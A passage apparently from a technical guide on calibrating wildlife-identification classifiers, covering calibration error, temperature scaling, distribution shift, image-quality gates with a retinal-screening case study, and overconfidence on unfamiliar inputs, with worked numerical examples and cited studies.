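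Narrow bins have the opposite problem of making a well-calibrated classifier look badly calibrated, because each bin may hold few photographs. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives ten photographs a confidence of 0.90, their accuracy will miss 0.90 by about 0.07 on average, by chance. With 1,000 photographs, the average miss will be less than 0.01. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of photographs, and two classifiers should be compared only on the same photographs with the same bins.

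The ECE can also hide poor calibration on rare species, because they contribute little to it. Suppose a classifier names 950 birds as Western Kingbirds and 50 as Couch's Kingbirds, all at a confidence of 0.90. It is right about 855 of the Westerns, or 90%, but only 25 of the Couch's, or 50%. Overall accuracy is 88%, so the ECE is just 0.02. To detect this miscalibration, the developer has to draw a separate diagram for each name the classifier gives, or for groups of names if the species are too rare to plot separately.

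Pooling data from different places can hide just as much calibration error. Schwinger and colleagues tested four bird-sound classifiers on eight collections of field recordings with expert labels. These classifiers work on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and give each species its own probability of being present, since several birds may sing at once. With 15 bins, the ECE of one classifier, Perch v2, ranged from 1.37 to 22.46 percentage points across the collections. On the pooled recordings it was 0.92 points, lower than on any single collection.

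A likely reason for the low pooled figure is that pooling adds many recordings from places where a given species doesn't live. A probability near zero is correct for all of them, so they dilute the errors made where the species does live. Opposite errors in different places can't explain the figure, because Perch v2 was underconfident on all eight collections. Schwinger and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that calibration seemed better for less frequent species. For Perch v2, the error for a species rose linearly with the number of samples that contained it. A classifier that gave almost everything a probability near zero would produce the same line, so the low errors for rare species may not mean their probabilities are trustworthy.

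### Temperature scaling

The most common way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number, T, before applying softmax:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

At T = 1 nothing changes. A higher temperature brings the logits closer together and lowers the top-choice confidence, which corrects overconfidence. A temperature below 1 does the opposite. Photograph A, the sharp photograph of a Western Kingbird, had logits of 5, 1, 0 and 0. Dividing them by T = 2 gives 2.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

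| Species | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 5 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Cassin's | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Couch's | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Tropical | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the species, so the classifier still answers "Western Kingbird" and its accuracy without a threshold stays the same. But with a threshold of 0.8, it would now withhold that answer. Developers should therefore correct the confidences before setting the threshold.

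To find T, the developer looks up the probability that the classifier gave to the true species of each photograph in the validation set. The penalty for a photograph is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is small when the probability is near 1 and grows quickly as it approaches 0. The developer chooses the temperature with the lowest average penalty.

Suppose that many photographs have the same logits as photograph A. Raising T from 1 to 2 increases the penalty from 0.03 to 0.26 for each bird that is a Western Kingbird, and reduces it from 4.03 to 2.26 for each that is a Cassin's Kingbird. The higher temperature gives a lower average penalty if more than about 12% of these birds are Cassin's. So a few confident mistakes are enough to raise the temperature, while a classifier that is nearly always right when its confidence is 0.97 keeps a temperature close to 1. Since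 there is only one number to find, a developer can try a range of values.

The usual reference for temperature scaling is a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) cites it among the work that revived interest in calibration by showing that modern neural networks can be badly miscalibrated straight after training. Recent wildlife models err in both directions, although people often take this finding to mean that neural networks are overconfident. Of the four bird-sound classifiers, Perch v2 and a ConvNeXt network were underconfident on every collection, while AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE were overconfident on most. A developer should therefore measure whether a model is overconfident or underconfident before correcting it.

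### Why better calibration rarely gives better ranking

Suppose the developer of the overconfident classifier in the table corrects its scores, so that 0.90 becomes 0.70, 0.98 becomes 0.92, and the scores in between move accordingly. A threshold of 0.8 on the new scale then accepts the photographs that used to score above about 0.94. Using that cutoff on the old scale would have given the same answers.

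This is true of any strictly increasing correction, meaning that if photograph A scored higher than photograph B before the correction, it still does afterwards. At a coverage of 75%, the system accepts the same 750 photographs out of 1,000 and makes the same mistakes on them. The risk–coverage curve and its gap from the ideal curve don't change. But the correction makes a threshold from Chow's rule meaningful, and it gives the photographer a percentage that matches how often the system is right.

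Rabanser and Papernot measure how much of the gap comes from bad ranking. For a given coverage, they compare the classifier's accuracy on the photographs it is most likely to get right with its accuracy on the photographs the score selects. The difference is the ranking error, and to reduce it, the system has to accept different photographs.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the gap from the ideal curve largely unchanged. A method that relabels doubtful pictures during training reduced the gap slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it the most.

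Some corrections make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every photograph in a bin the same corrected score. In the example, all 200 photographs in the fourth bin would get 0.70. A system that needed only 50 of them to reach its target coverage would have to pick them at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using histogram binning when deciding which answers to withhold, and against methods that adjust the logits of each class separately. They cite a 2024 study in which both consistently lowered the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

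With three or more species, temperature scaling can change which of two photographs has the higher top-choice confidence.

| Logits | Top-choice confidence at T = 1 | Top-choice confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The second photograph ranks higher at T = 1, but the first ranks higher at T = 2. The first photograph has one close rival and one distant one, while the second has two moderate rivals. The order depends on the difference between the top two logits at very low temperatures, and on how far the top logit is above the average at very high temperatures. With only two species, there is only one difference between logits, so changing the temperature can't change the order.

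Rabanser and Papernot cite conflicting results on whether this reordering helps. One study found that temperature scaling can improve the choice of which answers to withhold, while another argued that calibration can make it worse. They think the benefits are real but small, which fits their results on CIFAR-100. Since temperature scaling takes almost no compute, a developer can compare the risk–coverage curves before and after and keep whichever is better.

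They also suggest testing whether a better ranking is possible by training a second model to predict, from the network's internal features, whether each answer will be right. If this model identifies mistakes better than the confidence does, the features contain useful information that the confidence leaves out. If it doesn't, the ranking is probably close to the best available from that network.

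Because an ECE of zero doesn't make a classifier useful, Fisch and colleagues also report the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A classifier that assigns 0.80 to every picture and is right 80% of the time has a perfect ECE but a Brier score of 0.16, and no rescaling of its confidences can improve that. A classifier with the same accuracy that assigns 0.99 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong scores slightly worse, at 0.18. But it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a rescaling that preserves this order could bring its score close to zero.

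### Calibration in wildlife models

Much of the evidence on wildlife pictures comes from camera traps, which take a photograph or video when an animal passes. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2027) describes a classifier for African tropical forests with 61 classes of mammals and birds. The classifier had an ECE of 0.17 on videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda that were kept out of training and validation. In most bins, accuracy was higher than confidence. The highest-confidence bin seemed to be an exception, but it contained only six predictions, so a single mistake would have changed its accuracy by 17 percentage points.

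When a model is this underconfident, a threshold withholds too many answers. If confidence were 0.17 too low everywhere, answers with a confidence of 0.65 would be right 82% of the time, yet a threshold of 0.8 would withhold them all. Magaldi and colleagues advise against reading the scores as probabilities and recommend a correction, such as temperature scaling on held-out data, before using thresholds to sort videos or raise alarms.

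Two design choices may have contributed to the underconfidence. The developers trained the system with label smoothing, which set the target for the right species at about 0.95 instead of 1. The system also averages its scores over several frames of a video, which lowers the top score whenever the frames disagree. Neither choice is a mistake, but both change how often answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

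The figure of 0.17 also comes mostly from one habitat. Of the 19,061 test videos, 17,899 were from the forest interior, where accuracy was 89%, and 1,016 were from riverbanks, where birds and semi-aquatic animals are more common and accuracy was 72%. Calibration on the riverbank videos could be quite different without changing the pooled figure much. The project that recorded the test videos also supplied 165,942 of the training and validation videos, so the test doesn't show how well confidence would match accuracy in another forest.

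In *Automatic species identification from images for Aotearoa*, Wang, Schlumbom and colleagues (2025) faced the problem of rare species on a much larger scale. They trained networks at the University of Waikato on iNaturalist photographs of 14,991 New Zealand species, including animals, plants and fungi, and reached an accuracy of over 76%. They kept all the photographs from one observation together, in either the training set or the validation set, so that near-identical pictures of the same bird couldn't end up in both. They then fitted the temperature on the 226,402 validation images.

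That is plenty of data to fit one temperature, but too little to check each species. Wang and colleagues set aside 10% of each species' observations for validation, rounded down, with a minimum of one. A species with 2 to 19 observations had just one for validation, and thousands of species had fewer than ten images in total. This is too little data to tell whether predictions made with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time for a particular rare species. The temperature is fitted to all the photographs together, and most of them show common species.

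High confidence alone is not evidence of calibration. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) released a detector for British mammals and some birds and ran it on their whole dataset of 48,165 labelled animals and objects. Mean confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99 for every class, and only 13 detections fell below 0.4. But the detector had been trained on 80% of the data, so high confidence was to be expected. Fergus and colleagues themselves warn that a detector "can be confidently wrong", which is why a reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence.

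Fergus and colleagues also ran the detector on 4,820 test images that it hadn't seen in training, and mean confidence was again about 0.96 or higher for every class. But these images came from the same sites and cameras as the training images, and the researchers again reported confidence instead of accuracy against the labels. The results show that the detector's confidence stays high on new images from familiar cameras. How often it would be right at 0.97 confidence in a new wood is still unknown, and the researchers name a labelled test across sites as their most important next step.

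### New places, seasons and cameras

A classifier that is calibrated on one stream of photographs can be miscalibrated on another if the mix of species differs. Suppose the features visible in a photograph are four times as common in Couch's Kingbirds as in Tropical Kingbirds. Where the two species are equally common, the probability that the bird is a Couch's is 0.8. Where Tropical Kingbirds are nine times as common, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 9, and the probability falls to 0.31. A classifier that was calibrated where the species are equally common, and that uses only the photograph, will report 0.8 in both places. Migration can cause the same problem at a single feeder between May and November.

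A change in the pictures themselves can do more damage. Fixed cameras photograph the same background for months, so a network can learn to associate a species with a particular clearing. A different camera may have a different resolution or take infrared pictures at night. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a study of Canadian camera-trap images in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. If the confidences don't fall by as much, the classifier becomes overconfident.

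Rabanser and Papernot found that confidence also gets worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They tested networks on digitally corrupted pictures and on tissue images from a hospital that hadn't supplied any training data. As the corruption got worse, the accuracy at each coverage fell further below the ideal curve. Refitting the temperature at a new site can make the percentages match the accuracy again, but it can't repair the ranking. If the ranking has also worsened there, the developer will have to accept lower coverage or retrain the classifier.

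The bird-sound study shows that a correction fitted on one collection can make calibration much worse on another. Schwinger and colleagues fitted one temperature for each classifier on one collection and applied it to the other seven. For AudioProtoPNet, this reduced the miscalibration score on one collection from 11.74 percentage points to 0.21. On another, the same temperature moved the score from a nearly calibrated −1.19 to −12.35. It also worsened the score on the collection used for fitting, from −6.92 to −19.79. This can happen because the fitting minimises the logarithmic penalty, not the miscalibration score.

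They then fitted a separate correction for each species on the first ten minutes of each collection, about 120 five-second clips. In both experiments they also tried Platt scaling, which divides the logit by a temperature and then adds a constant. The constant can correct a classifier whose probabilities are all too low, which temperature alone can't do because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged in these classifiers. Platt scaling did only slightly better than temperature scaling in most cases when a single correction for all species was fitted on one collection. When fitted for each species on the first ten minutes, it improved the score in nearly every case. On one collection, it moved Perch v2's score from −15.93 to −2.24.

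These results suggest that a small amount of local data helps more than a large amount from elsewhere, but they probably overstate how well the method works. Opposite errors can cancel in the miscalibration score, so a score near zero doesn't prove that the probabilities are right. Also, if a species is silent for the first ten minutes, the correction has no positive examples of it to learn from.

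Fisch and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise inputs for which the confidence itself is unreliable. To prepare it for new conditions, they used artificially altered copies of the training data. When the system withheld the inputs this network identified instead of those with low confidence, one measure of calibration error across coverage levels fell by 18% to 25%. They don't claim that this will work for every change in conditions, because it depends on how well the alterations imitate that change.

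### A threshold that brought almost no gain

A threshold chosen on one set of images can also fail on another. Fergus adapted DeepFaune, an open classifier of European wildlife, to 28 classes of British mammals and birds. His system has two thresholds, one for the detector that finds animals and one for the classifier that then names them. He chose both on 4,626 validation images and applied them unchanged to 20,212 images from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project.

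| | Default thresholds | Thresholds tuned on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Average F1 over species | 0.850 | 0.837 |
| Average recall over species | 0.866 | 0.813 |
| F1 for empty images | 0.803 | 0.824 |
| F1 for cats | 0.763 | 0.837 |

Recall is the share of a species' images that the system identifies correctly. Precision is the share of the system's identifications of that species that are correct, and F1 combines the two. With the tuned thresholds, the system detected more of the empty images and mislabeled fewer images as cats, but it made fewer correct identifications of other species.

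The validation images gave little basis for a better choice. None of them was empty, while 2,857 of the new images were, so tuning could not measure how often the system would report an animal in an empty picture. The validation images were also so easy that average F1 was 0.958 at every classifier threshold tested from 0 to 0.5, which gave almost no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

The test is weaker evidence against withholding answers than it seems, because Fergus counted every withheld name as an error. By that measure, a stricter classifier threshold can never raise accuracy, however many wrong names it removes. The results don't include the selective risk (the error rate among the names given), which might have fallen. With a newer version of the classifier, tuning again had almost no effect, raising accuracy from 90.6% to 90.9% and average F1 from 0.857 to 0.858.

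### Rechecking on local photographs

Anyone who takes a classifier to a new place can check it with a few hundred labelled photographs.

1. **Collect photographs as they arrive.** Keep the blurred and empty ones, and cover the cameras and seasons in which the system will work. Ask an expert to label them without seeing the classifier's answers.
2. **Remove overlaps with the training data.** Fergus compared his new images with his training archive and found that 1,039 of the original 21,640 were exact copies of images already there. He removed every sequence that contained one. His check could not detect resized copies, so photographs from cameras that supplied no training images are safer still.
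3. **Split the photographs into two halves by camera or by visit.** Ten frames of one kingbird on one wire say little more than a single frame, and they should all go into the same half.
4. **Draw a reliability diagram from the first half.** Write the number of photographs next to each point, and look most closely at the bins around the threshold. With 100 independent photographs and a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy will usually fall between 72% and 88%, so a smaller gap may be chance. Draw separate diagrams for common and rare species if there are enough photographs.
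5. **Fit a temperature on the first half if the gap is larger than that.** With a few hundred photographs, one temperature for all species is more reliable than one for each.
6. **Set the threshold again on the corrected confidences, still using the first half.** Then measure coverage, selective risk and calibration on the second half, and compare them with the results from the old threshold. Keep the old settings if the new ones aren't clearly better.
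7. **Estimate the uncertainty by camera.** Recalculate the results many times, each time drawing a random selection of whole cameras or sites. When Fergus did this with MammalWeb contributors, a difference of 2.6 points between two models, which had looked certain when he resampled sequences of images, could no longer be told apart from zero.

The check needs repeating after a change of camera or an update to the classifier, and at least once each season. Between checks, a monthly sample of 50 answers from just above the threshold can give an early warning. With a mean confidence of 0.85, chance could still explain 10 wrong answers, but 20 would be a good reason to repeat the full check.

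## Recognising a photograph too poor to identify

A poor photograph has lost some of the marks that separate one species from another. Suppose a Western Kingbird is 22 centimetres long and has a white edge 3 millimetres wide on its tail. If the bird is 220 pixels long in the picture, each pixel covers about a millimetre and the white edge is three pixels wide. At ten times the distance, the bird is 22 pixels long and each pixel covers a centimetre. A camera records one average colour per pixel, so the white blends with the dark feathers beside it into a slightly paler brown, and enlarging the picture doesn't bring the edge back.

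Blur removes fine detail even from a picture with plenty of pixels, because it spreads the light from each point over its neighbours. Darkness hides small differences in shade because light arrives at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1% from one shot to the next, while a pixel that collects 100 varies by about 10%, which can hide the difference between a darker and a paler grey breast. Brightening the picture later magnifies the random variation along with the difference in shade. A branch in front of the bird hides whole marks but leaves everything else sharp.

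Some identifications need more detail than others. A white blur with a long, curved neck is still recognisable as a swan, but a much sharper picture of a small *Empidonax* flycatcher may not show which species it is, because several species in this genus look almost the same.

Aerial surveys give a rough idea of the image sizes involved. In *Challenges and solutions for automated avian recognition in aerial imagery*, Miao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used photographs of waterbirds off Cape Cod that experts had cropped to one bird each. Crops that the experts labelled as Black Scoters, a kind of sea duck, averaged 100 by 107 pixels, and those of White-winged Scoters 96 by 103. When the experts could tell only that the bird was one of these two, the crops averaged 56 by 61, about a third as many pixels. These smaller crops are good enough to identify a scoter but too poor to identify its species,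 so a single quality cutoff can't suit both tasks.

### Confidence on degraded photographs

Researchers measure what such damage does to a classifier by degrading clear, labelled pictures in steps. The best-known collection of these pictures is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. It has 15 kinds of damage, including blur, noise, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each. Confidence usually falls as the damage increases, but accuracy falls faster. Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet-C and similar pictures in 2019 and found that calibration generally got worse as the damage increased. Using clear pictures to correct the confidences beforehand didn't prevent this.

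In an invented example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 sees the same 1,000 kingbirds at three levels of blur.

| Blur | Accuracy without a threshold | Mean confidence | Answered | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.90 | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| Moderate | 60% | 0.74 | 450 | 68 | 15% |
| Heavy | 25% | 0.50 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The threshold withholds most of the answers for heavily blurred pictures, as it should. But the answers that still pass are wrong far more often, and a photographer who sees "85%" next to a name can't tell which row the picture belongs to. Raising the threshold recovers only part of the lost accuracy because, as Rabanser and Papernot found, corruption also worsens the ranking of answers by confidence.

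Artificially degraded photographs only approximate naturally poor ones. The artificial damage usually affects the whole picture evenly, whereas a distant kingbird may be a tiny smudge in a sharp landscape. The degraded picture also keeps its original label, even if no expert could still identify the bird. A network that guesses the species correctly from the background is then marked correct.

Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, measured difficulty on real photographs instead. In one of their two collections, from Kenya, 12 volunteers classified each picture, and difficulty was measured by the entropy of their votes, which is higher when they disagree more. Hockerts and colleagues then trained networks on labels that all, at least 90% or at least 66% of the volunteers agreed on, and tested them against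 an expert's labels.

Training on some disputed labels improved accuracy, particularly on pictures that volunteers found difficult, but it didn't help on a different collection. So a classifier may fail on a poor photograph because its developers trained it mostly on good ones, in which case better training may be more useful than rejecting the photograph. However, volunteers also disagree about clear pictures of species that look alike, so the evidence isn't specific to poor photographs.

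### The drift towards a constant guess

There is some order in how networks respond to unfamiliar pictures. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant guess. They call this guess the optimal constant solution. It is the output f that gives the lowest average loss over the N training examples if the network has to ignore the input:

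f* = the f that minimises (1/N) × Σ (from i = 1 to N) L(f, y_i)

Here y_i is the correct label of example i and L is the loss used in training. For an ordinary classifier, the solution gives each species a probability equal to its share of the training pictures. If the four kingbirds have equal numbers of pictures, each gets a probability of 0.25, which is below any sensible threshold, so the classifier withholds its answer.

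Kang and colleagues observed the drift on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a simple model to tell those inputs apart from the training data. The more easily the model could do this, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the constant guess.

They attribute the drift to how the network's layers process a picture. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and then adds learned constants. The weights respond strongly to patterns in the training pictures. An unfamiliar picture matches those patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants, which alone produced something close to the optimal constant solution in the networks they examined.

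The drift doesn't help a threshold reject poor photographs if one species dominates the training set. Miao and colleagues had 7,223 training pictures from Cape Cod, and 6,246 of them showed Common Eiders. If the confidence of a classifier trained on these pictures drifted all the way to each species' share of the training set, it would label a grey smear "Common Eider" with a confidence of 0.86, and a threshold of 0.8 would accept that answer.

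The drift also doesn't always happen. Kang and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved the outputs towards the constant guess, but adding random speckle moved them away from it, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A bird classifier might similarly mistake speckle for a streaked breast. Pictures altered on purpose to fool a network can also move its outputs away from the constant guess. The researchers don't claim to know in general when the drift will occur.

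Researchers have used a network's drift towards a constant guess to make it withhold answers. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for a right name, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for withholding. These rewards imply a confidence threshold of 0.8. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignores the picture should predict an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5, for every name. Withholding has a reward of 0, so the network withholds more often as its predictions drift towards this constant guess.

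On four datasets, this method earned more reward than an ordinary classifier as the pictures became less familiar. But the ordinary classifier was easy to beat because it had no threshold and so never withheld an answer. A classifier with a threshold earned more than either, although the researchers had calibrated it on the unfamiliar pictures, which a developer usually can't do. The results therefore don't show that predicting rewards is better than using an ordinary threshold chosen on a validation set.

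### Measuring quality without naming the bird

A system can also measure a photograph's quality separately from identifying the species. A no-reference quality score rates a picture without comparing it to an undamaged original. MANIQA, a model from 2022, divides a picture into patches, estimates a score and a weight for each, and takes the weighted average. Training on damaged pictures that people have rated brings this average close to the average human rating.

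The raters judged how good each picture looked and were not asked whether identifying marks such as wing bars were visible. A grainy photograph of a kingbird may get a low score even though it shows the white edge of the tail, while a beautiful portrait may get a high score even though a branch hides the tail. Such scores are more useful for filtering a large collection by quality, as Lawrence and colleagues did for RealBirdID, than for deciding whether a particular bird can be identified.

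Simpler measures have a related problem. *Quality-driven unsupervised data curation and robust learning method for bird image data* (2026) combines sharpness, contrast, edge strength and noise into one score for pictures from cameras at rivers and lakes. Its measure of sharpness compares each pixel with its neighbours. In a single row, this means adding the two neighbours' brightness values and subtracting twice the pixel's own. At a sharp edge with values of 0, 0, 100 and 100, the two middle pixels give 100 and −100. At a blurred edge with values of 0, 33, 67 and 100, they give only 1 and −1. The sharpness is the variance of these results over the whole picture.

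Plumage affects these measures as much as the camera does. A black cormorant and a white egret can get different scores in equally good pictures, so the method scales each measure within a species. This works for the labelled training pictures the method was designed to clean, but not for a new photograph whose species hasn't been identified yet.

The results also suggest that a low score is weak evidence that a bird is unidentifiable. A classifier trained on the cleaned collection averaged an F1 of 95.8% over all species and had an F1 of 96.4% on the lowest quality grade. Rejecting that grade would have discarded pictures that the classifier identified about as well as the others. The grades are relative, however, so the lowest-graded pictures in another collection could be much worse.

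A common mistake is to give a high score to a blurred bird among sharp twigs. To avoid this, a detector first draws a box around the bird, as Merlin's does, and the system measures the size and sharpness of the picture inside the box. But a large box can still contain mostly leaves. As with the scoters, the number of pixels needed depends on the species and the question, and more pixels don't guarantee a right answer. Miao and colleagues tested networks trained at Cape Cod on pictures of Long-tailed Ducks from Lake Michigan, which were three to four times larger. Even a version trained to do better on rare species named only 50.2% of these ducks correctly. Adapting it to the new site raised this to 80.9%, so the pictures were not the main problem.

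The most direct approach is to ask experts whether they can identify the bird in each training picture and train a model to predict their answers. Medical researchers have done this for photographs of the retina. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (2021) used labels from two eye doctors and counted a picture as gradable only if it showed the whole optic disc, because that area is important for diagnosis. A bird version could require a visible tail for kingbirds and a visible bill for swans.

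Experts don't always agree about what is identifiable. The two doctors agreed with a kappa of about 0.6, comparable to earlier studies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If two experts each accept three quarters of the pictures, a kappa of 0.6 means that they disagree on 15% of them. A model trained on their labels also learns what people can see in pictures from particular cameras, and the retinal model was not tested on pictures from elsewhere.

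The judgement that a photograph is too poor to identify also needs its own output, separate from the list of species. Miao and colleagues first made "Unknown Scoter" a class alongside Black Scoter and White-winged Scoter, so the network had to separate birds that look alike because they belong to the same species. It assigned 40.7% of the Black Scoters and 61.9% of the White-winged Scoters to the unknown class, even though experts had been able to identify them. Without the unknown class, the same type of network got 96.3% of the Black Scoters right, up from 55.6%.

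### A gate that rejects 100 photographs

A developer can use any of these scores as a quality gate, which rejects a photograph before the system names the bird. The classifier in the earlier invented example named 850 of 1,000 validation photographs correctly. Suppose a gate rejects 100 of those photographs, 60 of which the classifier would have named correctly. The gate removes 40 wrong names, so the error rate falls from 15% to 12.2% (110 of 900). The confidence threshold of 0.5 also withheld 100 names, but it removed 60 wrong ones and lowered the error rate to 10%.

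The gate might still help when combined with a threshold. The table shows four ways to treat the 100 rejected photographs, with a penalty of 5 for a wrong name and 1 for withholding an answer.

| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name them all | 60 | 40 | 0 | 200 |
| Reject them all with the gate | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold of 0.8, confidence reliable on poor pictures | 41 | 4 | 55 | 75 |
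| Threshold of 0.8, confidence too high on poor pictures | 50 | 25 | 25 | 150 |

If confidence is reliable on poor pictures, the threshold alone has a lower total penalty than the gate, because it keeps 41 right answers and lets through only 4 wrong ones. If confidence is too high, the gate has the lower penalty. With these penalties, the gate helps only if more than a fifth of the names it blocks that would have passed the threshold are wrong. The share is 4 out of 45 (9%) in the third row and 25 out of 75 (33%) in the fourth. To find this share, a developer has to run the classifier on the rejected photographs too, which is easy on a validation set.

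### Rejected images in Thai clinics

The costs in the table apply only if withholding an answer is a minor nuisance. It was a serious burden with the system studied in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). Google had developed the system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

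Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Patients could wait up to 10 weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, while the system could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes. The developers had designed it to reject images below a set quality to protect its accuracy.

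It rejected more than a fifth of them. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean missing work or finding transport. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* (2020), so a retake also held up the queue.

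The rejection rate alone doesn't prove that the gate was too strict. Patients can lose their sight if the disease is missed, and preventing that may justify many unnecessary trips. As with the 100 bird photographs, whether the gate was too strict depends on how many of the rejected images the system would have read correctly. The nurses believed that many showed healthy eyes, which is a reason to check but not a measurement. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports a larger trial in Thailand's national screening programme, which referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients to specialists. That figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many were due to the gate.

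At first, every patient with an ungradable image received an automatic referral. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed these images together with the patients' records. This reduced the burden of referrals without lowering the standard for image quality.

Accuracy tests can easily miss this problem. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (2023) reviewed 31 tests of named systems on outside data and found that most excluded ungradable images from the analysis. In the tests that kept them, the systems rejected more images than human graders did.

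A quality check can also accept far too many poor images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a system at a health centre in Moga, India, that accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders had found 50 of the eyes ungradable, and the system rejected only 4 of those. Of the 50, 21 had cataracts, and the system accepted all of them.

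### When a gate is worth having

In a bird app, a gate is most useful when the photographer can still take another picture. A check for darkness or a bird that is too small in the frame needs little computing power and can run on the phone, so the app can show a message such as "too far away" before the bird leaves. If the app first has to send the picture to a server for a full identification, the advice may come too late.

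Nobody can retake an old photograph, so for old photographs the gate is useful only if it removes wrong names that the threshold would have let through. It can do this when the classifier is overconfident on poor pictures. If the classifier's confidence is reliable on them, the gate mostly discards right answers, and the developer can show the quality score as a warning instead.

In either case, the photographer should be able to ask for an answer anyway, as long as a wrong name does little harm. A developer can also give an expert a shuffled sample of rejected and accepted photographs each month. The gate is too strict if the expert can name most of the rejected birds, and too lenient if many of the accepted ones are unidentifiable.

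## Recognising a picture of something the classifier was never taught

A common first exercise in machine learning is to train a network to tell birds from forests. *[Lesson 1] Bird/Forest classifier predicts "Bird" for unrelated images*, a post on the fast.ai course forum, describes one such classifier that labelled photographs of cars and books "bird" with over 99% confidence. This is only one user's report, but a small invented example shows how such an error can happen.

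Suppose the network uses only one feature, the share of the picture that looks like leaves, and the bird's logit minus the forest's logit equals 5 − 10 × that share.

| Picture | Leafy share | Difference between logits | Probability of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 90% | −4 | 0.02 |
| Bird on a branch | 20% | 3 | 0.95 |
| Car | 0% | 5 | 0.99 |

The car scores higher as a bird than the real bird does because it has even fewer leaves. Leafiness separates birds from forests well, so the network did not need to learn to detect wings or a bill. Softmax divides all the probability between the two labels, bird and forest.

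Raising the threshold may not remove such mistakes. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on digits mixed with 31,460 characters from 50 alphabets, excluding characters that looked like digits. At the strictest threshold, a confidence of 1, it still accepted 5,644 images, 343 of which were not digits, so the error rate could not fall below 6.1%. When the test contained only digits, a threshold had removed every error.

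### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for every network in a large family, some inputs produce near-certain answers. ReLU is a step between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because of it, the network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

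For almost any input, multiplying all its values by a large enough number puts it in a region where it stays as the multiplier grows. From then on, the differences between logits grow roughly in proportion to the multiplier. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives a top-choice confidence of 0.73, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent such high confidence, because it divides the differences by a fixed number, which a larger multiplier offsets. A threshold doesn't help either, because the confidence eventually passes any level below 1.

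The proof assumes that no two classes have logits that change in exactly the same way within a region, which very likely holds in a trained network, and that inputs can grow without limit. No pixel can be brighter than white, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs. The theorem is also compatible with the drift towards a constant guess that Kang and colleagues observed, because it concerns inputs whose signal keeps growing, while they measured what often happens with real pictures that match the learned patterns poorly.

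Hein and colleagues also proved that a different type of network, which scores an input by its distance from stored training examples, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from those examples. High confidence far from the training data therefore depends on the network's design.

### A squirrel is easier to reject than an unlisted kingbird

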